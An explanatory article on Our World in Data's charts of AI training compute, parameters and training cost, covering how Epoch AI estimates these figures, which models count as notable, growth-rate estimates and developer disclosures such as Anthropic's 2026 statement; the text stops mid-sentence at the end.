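# Our World in Data's charts of AI training compute and model scale

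## What the charts show and which models they include

Our World in Data, which publishes free charts and articles on long-run trends, maintains interactive charts on the growing scale of AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI's computing power, data and investment, collects the figures and estimates the ones that developers do not publish. Our World in Data then converts units, sorts models into categories, draws the charts and explains them to a general reader.

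The central chart is a scatter plot with one dot for each model. The horizontal axis shows the model's release date, starting in 1950, and the vertical axis shows its training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train it. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which chip makers use for the number of these operations a processor performs per second.

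Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* uses Epoch AI's definition of training compute, which covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict data, and the fine-tuning that follows. A combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations, and an operation on a 16-bit number counts the same as one on a 32-bit number. For some older models, which worked with whole numbers, Epoch AI counts integer operations instead of floating-point ones. The total excludes experiments and abandoned runs because researchers seldom mention compute that did not go directly into the final model, as Epoch AI explained in a footnote to *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022).

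The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each equal step upward multiplies the number by ten. The chart needs this scale because the values range from around 3 × 10^4 FLOP, where the trend line starts in the early 1950s, to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026. On a logarithmic axis, steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster doubling. But the scale also makes errors look small. If an estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the dot moves by only about half a step.

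### Parameters, data, counts and cost

Other charts show the number of parameters in a model or the amount of data used to train it. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Veronika Samborska compares them to knobs in Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). Training data is measured by the number of examples a model learns from, which for language models means tokens, or words and pieces of words. The earliest system shown is Theseus, a mechanical mouse built by Claude Shannon in 1950 that used relay circuits to learn its way through a maze. It has 40 parameters and 40 data points, one for each wall it bumped into. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-4, was trained on almost 13 trillion tokens.

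Samborska reported that since 2010 parameters had doubled about every year, training data every nine to ten months and compute every six months. These rates roughly agree. For most models, compute grows with parameters multiplied by data, so if parameters double each year and data grows 2.3- to 2.5-fold, compute should grow 4.6- to 5-fold. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, a loose but reasonable match for three trend lines fitted to somewhat different sets of models. Our World in Data has also plotted compute against parameters. In that chart, a model with high compute for its size was usually trained on a great deal of data.

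Another group of charts counts what Epoch AI calls large-scale models, those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts a model once for each country where its authors' institutions are based. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) can likewise count a model under several domains, or fields of use, so the country or domain counts can add up to more than the total number of models. The country chart's short description refers only to the location of the primary organisation, which is hard to reconcile with the note on multiple counting, and the underlying list of countries in Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) has a separate "Multinational" entry. Anyone who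 needs exact national shares would do better to count from Epoch AI's own file. Because the 10^23 threshold is fixed while hardware gets cheaper, these counts would keep rising even if the leading developers stopped building larger models.

Our World in Data also had a cost chart, *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025), which showed costs in 2023 dollars from an Epoch AI study. Its data dated from June 2024. By November 2026 the chart's address opened Samborska's article instead.

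### From 123 models to over 3,700

The data began as an academic project. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) worked out the training compute of 123 milestone systems. The best-known earlier attempt, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI in 2018, covered 15.

Epoch AI took over the dataset and kept adding to it. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) presented a companion list of 81 models above 10^23 FLOP. The team searched benchmark leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages other than English, and found Chinese-language media especially useful. A separate table listed another 86 models that may have exceeded this threshold but whose developers had released too little information to confirm it. Epoch AI's public data hub opened in June 2024 with more than 800 notable models and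 more than 180 large-scale ones. The total was over 3,000 in September 2025 and over 3,700 in late November 2026.

The total of 800 counted only notable models, whereas the later totals count every model that Epoch AI records. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the documentation took on this wider scope in July 2025. The main Our World in Data chart still shows only notable models, and it leaves out any model without a figure for the chosen quantity, so it has far fewer than 3,700 dots.

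### The 2026 redesign

In April 2026, Our World in Data had separate charts for training compute, parameters and training data. The compute chart, *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain*, showed each model as a dot coloured by field, such as language or vision, and measured compute in petaFLOP. One petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP appeared at 50 billion petaFLOP.

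By the end of November, the old web addresses for the parameters and training data charts both led to a single chart, "Notable AI models". One menu sets the quantity on the vertical axis and another sets the colours. Compute is now shown in plain FLOP, the unit lawmakers use for their thresholds, so readers no longer have to do a conversion that was easy to get wrong.

The most useful addition is a colour scheme that separates reported figures from estimated ones. For each model, Epoch AI lists one or more methods it used to find the training compute. If "Reported" is among them, Our World in Data colours the model as reported by the developer. Every other model with a compute figure counts as estimated by Epoch AI, including a few for which Epoch AI has not yet recorded a method. The split is coarse because "estimated" covers both careful counts of operations from a published design and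 guesses from a model's test scores, though the two deserve very different amounts of trust.

Our World in Data retrieved the data on 26 November 2026, but the same page gives 12 March 2025 as the "last updated" date. The March date seems to be a version label that stays the same when the data is updated, because the files behind the country chart list a dataset version of 12 March 2025 alongside an access date of 19 August 2026 and an update cycle of 31 days. The retrieval date therefore shows how current the data is. The charts in Samborska's article can also update, but its text keeps the numbers from January 2025. The model it calls the "most compute-intensive", at 50 billion petaFLOP, used a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI now gives for Grok 4.

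### Which models count as notable

To enter the database at all, a model must have reliable documentation, must learn from data and must exist as something that a team actually trained. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, part of its documentation, then marks a model as notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
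- more than a million monthly active users;
- the best performance of its time, typically on a recognised benchmark (a standard test that other researchers use);
- comparable historical significance;
- a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that it matters as much as the models above.

Epoch AI's main data page gives the citation threshold as 1,000, the same as in the 2022 project, but its documentation gives it as 5,000. The lower number may be out of date. The difference matters little for a commercial chatbot, which will qualify by cost or number of users anyway, but it could determine whether a small model from a university paper with 2,000 citations is included.

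The cost test bears more directly on the trend because cost and compute rise together, so a model that qualifies by cost is included for its size. The threshold depends on the most expensive model so far. If that model cost $300 million, the threshold is $3 million. The test seems to be a later addition, since Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an analysis with data up to May 2024, defines notability only by citations, benchmarks, history and use. A trend line through today's notable models is therefore based on a somewhat different kind of sample from the one in that analysis. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch AI prefers the version with the most compute, which excludes many smaller versions.

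Coverage is also uneven. As of June 2026, the full database held 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onward, compared with 131 and 152 from 2010 to 2018. It held 215 models of all kinds from before 2010, mostly ones that textbooks and reviews mention. Epoch AI warns that coverage is probably worse for specialised fields such as audio generation. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but lesser ones can take months, so the most recent part of the chart is incomplete at first.

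### The growth trend

The usual reading of the chart, which Giattino and Samborska give in *Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months*, is that compute doubled about every 21 months until around 2010 and has doubled roughly every six months since. The evidence for the earlier rate is thin, because Sevilla and colleagues fitted their estimate of 21.3 months, with a range of 17 to 29, to 19 models spread over 58 years. The estimate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The evidence for a break around 2010 is much stronger, and moving the break to 2012 barely changes the result.

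For the years since 2010, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) puts growth at 4.4-fold a year. To turn a yearly factor into a doubling time, divide 12 months by the number of doublings in a year:

doubling time = 12 / log₂(4.4) = 12 / 2.14 ≈ 5.6 months

Compute that doubles exactly every six months grows fourfold a year. On the chart, that line is hard to tell apart from the line for 4.4-fold annual growth, but from 2010 to 2026 fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 4 billion and 4.4-fold growth by about 20 billion.

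Giattino and Samborska's own example shows faster growth than either. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times the training compute of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made a breakthrough 11 years earlier, in 2012. That is 26.6 doublings in 132 months, or one every five months, which equals 5.3-fold growth a year. At 4.4-fold growth a year, training compute would have increased by a factor of only about 12 million over the same period.

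The example is faster because it joins two unusually large models. Epoch AI uses the term frontier model for one that was among the top ten by training compute at its release, and its analysis of data up to May 2024 found different rates for different selections:

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
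| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| All notable models | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2-fold | 7.2 months |
| Frontier models | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9-fold | 4.3 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 3.7 months |

A trend line through all notable models runs through the middle of the cloud of dots. Models trained with little compute keep that middle low, because a small system can still qualify as notable by setting a record on a narrow benchmark or collecting thousands of citations. A top-ten list leaves these models out. In the 2010s, the upper edge of the cloud rose 6.9-fold a year while the middle rose 3.2-fold, so the gap between them widened by a factor of 2.2 a year, or about 2,000 over a decade.

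The upper line isn't necessarily the steeper one. Epoch AI found that frontier growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, close to the rate for notable models as a whole. A plausible reason, which Epoch AI offers without much confidence, is that developers had been catching up with computing power that was already available, and going further required large dedicated clusters. The 4.2 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017 that used over ten times the compute of any earlier model. Including them lowers the rate after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year, because early outliers raise the start of the trend line and make it flatter.

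The 9.5-fold growth of language models partly reflects a low starting point. They were small in 2017 and caught up with the largest models in other fields around 2020. Since then, the ten largest language models have grown about fivefold a year.

The choice of years can matter as much as the choice of models. Amodei and Hernandez's 15 systems gave a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, far faster than anything Epoch AI reports for notable models. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their larger dataset to nearly the same years, they got 3.7 months, so the small sample was not the main reason for the fast estimate. The period happened to end just after the AlphaGo systems appeared. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, whereas growth at the 3.4-month rate would have made it about 500 times.

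## How training compute, parameters and cost are estimated

By November 2026, Epoch AI had training compute figures for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database. Our World in Data lists five possible sources for such a figure: the developer's own report, a count of operations, the hardware used, the cost of training, and benchmark scores. These are ordered roughly from most to least reliable.

When a developer publishes a total for training compute, Epoch AI enters it directly, though the units may need converting. Some researchers count a combined multiply-and-add as one operation, so their totals have to be doubled. Others report compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

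### Counting operations

If a developer doesn't report the total training compute but describes the model and its training data, Epoch AI can count the operations. It prefers this method to working from the hardware, according to the *Estimation* section of its documentation.

Training a neural network repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the model processes an example and makes a prediction. Each connection between two artificial neurons requires two operations, multiplying a number by a weight and adding the result to a running sum. The backward pass calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because every layer requires two calculations of roughly the forward pass's size. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to calculate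 the changes to the previous layer's weights. The total is six operations per connection, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

In a typical language model, each parameter serves about one connection for each token, which gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and for a language model the examples are tokens. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on one pass through 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

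The formula doesn't suit convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. They apply the same parameters at many positions in an image, so they perform far more than six operations per parameter. Epoch AI counts their connections instead.

Sparse models need the opposite correction. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so only the parameters used for each token count towards compute. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, putting the total into the formula would overstate its compute by a factor of 20.

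Epoch AI's worked example is the larger version of the original Transformer, the 2017 design on which most language models are based. It adds up the operations for one token in a forward pass:

| Part of the model | Number | Operations each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sublayers, which relate tokens to each other | 18 | 2.6 million | 46 million |
| Fully connected sublayers | 12 | 17 million | 201 million |
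| Final layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary | 1 | 61 million | 61 million |
| Whole model | | | about 310 million |

Training used 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass gives 3 × 3.1 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^9 ≈ 7 × 10^18 FLOP.

The simple formula gives a higher answer of 9.6 × 10^18, which is 6 × 213 million parameters × 7.5 billion. Most of the gap comes from a slip in Epoch AI's worked example. Each attention sublayer has 16 parallel parts, called heads, and the example gives each head an input of 64 numbers. In the published Transformer, the input to each head is all 1,024 numbers that represent a token. Correcting this raises the layer-by-layer count to 9.3 × 10^18. The slip changes the answer by a factor of only 1.3, which is small compared with the uncertainty in many other entries.

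The documentation's formula for convolutional layers contains a mistake that matters more to anyone who reuses it. The formula uses the dimensions of the image instead of those of the filter. Epoch AI's older guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, gives the correct version in its layer table. For the 400-by-400-pixel images in that guide's example, the wrong formula gives about 10^12 operations, while the correct one gives 1.6 × 10^8.

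### Working from hardware and time

Developers sometimes disclose which chips they used and for how long, but not enough about the model to count operations. The calculation is then:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

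Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. OpenAI reported that one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. The V100's peak speed is 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI disclosed neither the number format nor the utilization, so Epoch AI had to assume both. The database counts 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally, but chips perform 16-bit operations much faster, so the assumed format affects the estimate. Among the chips in papers from 2021 that Epoch AI examined, average peak speed was 65 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 366 × 10^12 for 16-bit numbers. Choosing the wrong format could change an estimate by a factor of almost six. By default, Epoch AI assumes 32-bit numbers for models trained before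 2019 and 16-bit numbers for large corporate models after that. It fills in the database's number-format field with the help of a language model, which made errors on 4% of 192 test cases.

Utilization is harder to look up. The database has the preferred measure of it for only 63 models, so most hardware estimates assume a typical value. Epoch AI gives a usual range of 30–50% for large distributed runs. The older guide cites published values of 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. ImageGPT's estimated compute would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP if its utilization were 50% instead of 30%.

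Epoch AI also applied both methods to a few models for which it had enough information, and the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. Training Llama 2 70B used 1.72 million Nvidia A100 chip-hours, which at an assumed 40% utilization gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, within 10% of the estimate based on parameters and tokens.

### Inferring compute from cost or benchmark scores

Training compute can also be estimated from a known budget. Dividing the budget by the hourly price of one chip gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to compute. The estimate depends heavily on what the budget covered. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, had a budget of about $3 million, which included experiments and smaller models. The final run used only 37% of the project's energy, so treating the whole budget as the cost of that run would overstate its compute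 by a factor of about 2.7.

Benchmark scores are the last resort, for models whose developers disclose almost nothing. Epoch AI first collects models with known training compute and their scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then finds the point on the curve that matches the undisclosed model's score. In its simplest form, with scores running from 0 to 1, the curve and its inverse are:

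score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log C))

log C = (ln(score / (1 − score)) − a) / b

C is training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the known models. Epoch AI checks the curves by holding back some of the scores, and it combines the results with whatever is known about the developer's computing resources.

The curve flattens at high scores, so the method is least precise there. A rise from 90% to 95% moves the estimate of log C nearly four times as far as a rise from 50% to 55%. The method also assumes that the undisclosed model used compute about as efficiently as the known ones. A developer with better data or algorithms can reach the same score with less compute, and the curve will then overestimate the compute its model used. To limit this error for leading models from 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

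Researchers who study how benchmark scores depend on compute must exclude these entries, because the entries' compute figures come from a curve that already assumes this relationship. Including them would make the relationship look stronger than the evidence supports. They are easy to remove using the estimation method field in Epoch AI's file. Our World in Data's colours are too coarse to identify them because they only separate reported values from estimated ones.

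### Whether the total includes fine-tuning

The definition that Our World in Data takes from Epoch AI includes fine-tuning, but *Estimation* assigns fine-tuning compute to a separate column, so the conflict is within Epoch AI's documentation. Both statements could be true if the separate column only shows how much of the total went to fine-tuning. But in a copy of the data on DataHub, a site that republishes datasets, the file of frontier models has another column for the sum of base-model and fine-tuning compute. That column would be redundant if the main column always held the sum.

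The stated rule is to include fine-tuning compute, but many of the figures probably cover pretraining alone. Only 260 of the 3,731 models have an entry for fine-tuning compute, and both calculations in Epoch AI's notes for Llama 2 70B use only the hours and tokens from pretraining. Readers can check a model's notes to see whether its figure includes fine-tuning.

### Counting parameters

Parameter counts are easier to find, and the database has them for 2,377 models. Developers often publish the number. Otherwise, Epoch AI adds up the parameters layer by layer or, if the code is public, loads the model and counts them. A fully connected layer from N neurons to M neurons has about N × M parameters. For a table that turns each word into a list of numbers, the parameter count is the vocabulary size times the length of each list. Looking up a word takes no arithmetic, so these parameters add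 to a model's size but not to its compute.

For the 2017 Transformer, Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 210 million parameters, close to the 213 million that the developers reported. The match is partly luck, because two errors offset each other. The mistake about head size leaves out about 53 million parameters, but Epoch AI also counts three separate word tables of 31 million parameters each, while the published model uses one table for all three purposes.

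Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts all of a model's parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, that includes every expert, while the compute formula uses only the active ones. The highest count Samborska mentions, 1.6 trillion for QMoE, is for a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model can appear near the top of the parameters chart and much lower on the compute chart. On a chart of both measures, it may misleadingly appear to have been trained on little data for its size, because each token used only a small part of the model.

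### Training cost in dollars

Our World in Data's cost figures follow a method that Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) described in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. A developer still has its chips after a training run, so charging their full price to one model would overstate its cost. The team instead charged only the value that the hardware lost during the run, an approach known as amortization. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear:

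hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The team calculated the hourly cost of a chip from its loss of value, taken as 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, and the 8,760 hours in a year. The chip's value includes its share of the server and the network. If that value is $30,000, an hour of training costs about $1.10 per chip. The team then added the cost of electricity, including cooling and power distribution. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million.

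The largest cost left out is staff. For four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of development, and pay and equity for research staff made up 29–49% of it. Experiments, failed runs and other development work raised total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. This fuller estimate still excludes the cost of data centre buildings and of buying training data.

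Cost estimates for individual models are rough. For models trained on GPUs, the graphics chips that most developers use, the team's 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. The interval is wider for models trained on Google's TPU chips, which have no market price because Google doesn't sell them. One of the few available checks is Meta's OPT-175B, whose developers recorded a cost of $1.98 million. The amortized estimate was $700,000, and an estimate from cloud rental prices was $1.5 million. On average, estimates from rental prices were about twice the amortized ones, but the team considered rental prices too high for developers that own their chips or have private rental deals.

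The growth rate is more certain. For frontier models, amortized cost rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and estimates based on rental prices gave almost the same rate. Compute grew faster than cost because each dollar bought more computation as chips improved. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found less consistent growth, with costs rising about threefold a year across all the systems studied but only 1.6-fold for the largest. The rate may have risen since 2024, as Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 3.5-fold a year.

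Our World in Data updated its cost data in October 2025, replacing the June 2024 version. The new file covers 48 models. The newest, a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth from April 2025, was 20 months old by December 2026. The file includes xAI's Grok-3 but not Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million to train.

### Confidence labels

Epoch AI gives most entries a confidence label. Since June 2024, each label has stood for a 90% interval, so the true value should fall within the stated range about nine times out of ten if the labels are well calibrated.

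| Label | Accurate within | Range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | Published figures, or technical details that leave little to assume |
| Likely | 10 times | 10^24 to 10^26 | A sound method with less reliable or ambiguous inputs |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | Plausible ranges for undisclosed details, or comparison with similar models |

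An entry with an assumed utilization can still be labeled Confident, because the usual range of 30–50% is much narrower than a factor of three. Larger uncertainty can move an entry down to Likely, as with MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers trained it on one V100 for a week but didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's fastest circuits. These missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

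Each entry has a single confidence label, set by the least certain of its compute, parameter and data figures. That is usually compute, so a model can be labeled Speculative even when its number of parameters is known exactly. Epoch AI marks Speculative models with a small question mark on its own charts.

The line between Likely and Speculative is partly a matter of judgement. Under the definitions that Our World in Data reproduces, a detailed leak about the number of chips can support a Likely label. But in *Estimation*, Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative entry, because the estimates of that model's hardware and training time came from second-hand reports.

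## How accurate the figures are for the newest models

The compute chart is least certain for the newest models. Leading developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so Epoch AI has to infer it from indirect evidence or leave it blank.

The training compute figure is usually blank for the most recent leading models. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that about half of all models are missing from Our World in Data's compute chart because researchers can't produce even a rough estimate. Most of the missing ones are leading models. Hannah Ritchie, who works at Our World in Data, also published a timeline of the leading models. It contains no figures reported by developers, and almost every model from the past year lacks even an estimate. Epoch AI generally adds major models within two weeks of their release, so slow data entry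 can't explain the gaps. Epoch AI's list of frontier models ranks them by compute, so a model without a figure can't be included there either.

These gaps make the top of the chart hard to read. Grok 4 still led Epoch AI's data in mid-2026, a year after its release. Perhaps no developer had trained a larger model since then, or perhaps larger models existed but had no figure. Estimates of xAI's own runs vary widely too. Some observers thought the company might have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, while others put it closer to 10^26, as reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

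Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) warn in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that indirect estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Errors that large are the worst case, for entries that Epoch AI labels Speculative. They want developers to publish their training compute so that outsiders can tell how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Chip factories and power supplies limit the growth of compute, but better methods face fewer physical limits and could bring faster progress.

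### Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of its models' training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

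Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same points on social media that day. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage through disclosure but thought the subject had become too important to keep private, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish also believed that Anthropic trained its models more efficiently than its rivals did, but acknowledged that the company couldn't see its rivals' data. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence about other companies' models.

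Anthropic gave no totals for individual models and did not fully explain how it counted. McCandlish confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. But the word "most" allows for exceptions, and in the same discussion Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of model sizes, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

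A similar correction had come in 2025, when Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, after he published an article. According to his update, quoted in Willison (2025), the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Both disclosures set an upper limit without giving a value. A model below 10^26 FLOP could have used 9 × 10^25 or 10^25, so its exact position on the chart is still unknown.

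Kaplan's remark about public estimates doesn't show that Epoch AI was wrong. Almost none of the past year's leading models has an Epoch AI figure, so in most cases there is nothing to compare with the new limit. Nesov's own estimate for the Opus 4 series of Claude models is a clearer example of a guess that was probably too high. After the disclosure, Nesov changed several assumptions:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
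|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Scale of hardware | 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 25,000 H100 chips |
| Compute from the six-operations formula | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Nesov's revised compute estimate is about a quarter of the original. The revision halved the assumed hardware and also switched from 8-bit to 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast. Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, so the estimate isn't independent support for it. Several other combinations of assumptions would also have brought the total below 10^26.

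Outsiders may overestimate a model's training compute because they infer it from performance. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores without improving its pretraining result. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, the company's reasoning model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while o3 scored 149, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anyone estimating compute from these scores could therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

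Estimating training compute from a model's performance can also give a figure that is too low. Transformer reported that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. An estimate based only on Grok 4's performance would therefore understate the compute used to train it.

### GPT-5 and what counts as training

Even if developers disclosed everything, people would still have to decide what to count as training compute. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate includes a wide range for the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds.

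This stage used to matter little for the total. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods for training reasoning models then made it worthwhile to spend far more on post-training. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute and pretraining stayed the same, the total would change as follows:

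| Time since the start | Post-training as a share of pretraining | Total compute, with pretraining as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1% | 1.01 |
| 4 months | 10% | 1.1 |
| 8 months | 100% | 2 |
| 12 months | 1,000% | 11 |

This is only an illustration, and Epoch AI doubted that such growth could last much more than a year. But GPT-5 came out 11 months after September 2024, and by then small differences in the assumed growth could greatly change the estimate of total training compute. An outsider who knew GPT-5's pretraining compute exactly could still estimate its total compute as several times too high or too low.

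Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5. New post-training methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, although this figure comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark. OpenAI could therefore build a better model from a smaller base. Applying the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon.

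The amounts are less certain than the ranking. Epoch AI uses a pretraining cost of about $200 million for GPT-4.5 to illustrate the savings. But in a footnote to the same article, it says the model probably cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it puts at around $500 million. Its two figures for GPT-4.5 therefore differ by a factor of up to 2.5.

The comparison also covers only the final training run. Using press reports of OpenAI's projections, Epoch AI estimated that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. The chart counts only compute that goes into the finished model, so it would show a decrease even if the total compute used in development rose.

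A single training run may use only a small fraction of Anthropic's total compute. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million, or 1% of that quarter's spending. The rest isn't all research, since Anthropic also has to run its models for customers. But the comparison helps explain how Kaplan could report fairly small training runs and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic now publishes how it divides its compute as one of the measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

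The final training run is harder to define when developers reuse models. A developer can train one base model and release several products from it, each with additional training. In *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.8 shares its pretraining with Opus 4.0. If a base model takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and each of four products made from it adds 10^25, then each product's total, including the base, is 9 × 10^25. Those totals add up to 3.6 × 10^26, but the developer used only 1.2 × 10^26, because the sum counts the base four times. Including the base still makes sense when describing a single product.

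Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, creates a bigger ambiguity. If a model uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP for its own training but learns from one that used 3 × 10^26, its total could be 2 × 10^25 or 3.2 × 10^26, a 16-fold difference, depending on whether the larger model's compute is included. Epoch AI raises the same question about larger models that generate training data for smaller ones. The definition on Our World in Data's chart covers pretraining and fine-tuning but doesn't mention the larger model's compute.

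These choices could make published totals hard to compare. In a comment on Ritchie's article, Kevin Lacker objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways and that an operation on an older chip isn't worth the same as one on a newer system. That is a good reason for developers to publish their counting rules along with their totals. Even totals counted under slightly different rules would be more useful than no figure or a guess that could be wrong by a factor of 30.

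### Why the estimates are still useful

Epoch AI labels its uncertainty, publishes notes on how it estimated each entry, and invites readers to report mistakes. Anyone who disagrees with an assumption can use the notes to change it and recalculate the estimate.

Knowing how many chips a company has can also rule out some extreme guesses. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably for months. Such a run was unlikely because OpenAI also needed its chips for experiments and customers. This check gets weaker as companies buy more chips. When a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about 1% of a developer's quarterly compute spending, it is hard to estimate the size of any one run from the developer's budget.

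The strongest support for the long-term trend is the enormous range of the data. Since the early 1950s, training compute has risen by more than 20 orders of magnitude, so a tenfold error moves a dot by less than a twentieth of that range. Its effect on a trend line depends on the number of years covered. With the same number of models in each year, an error in the final year changes the slope of an ordinary straight-line fit by:

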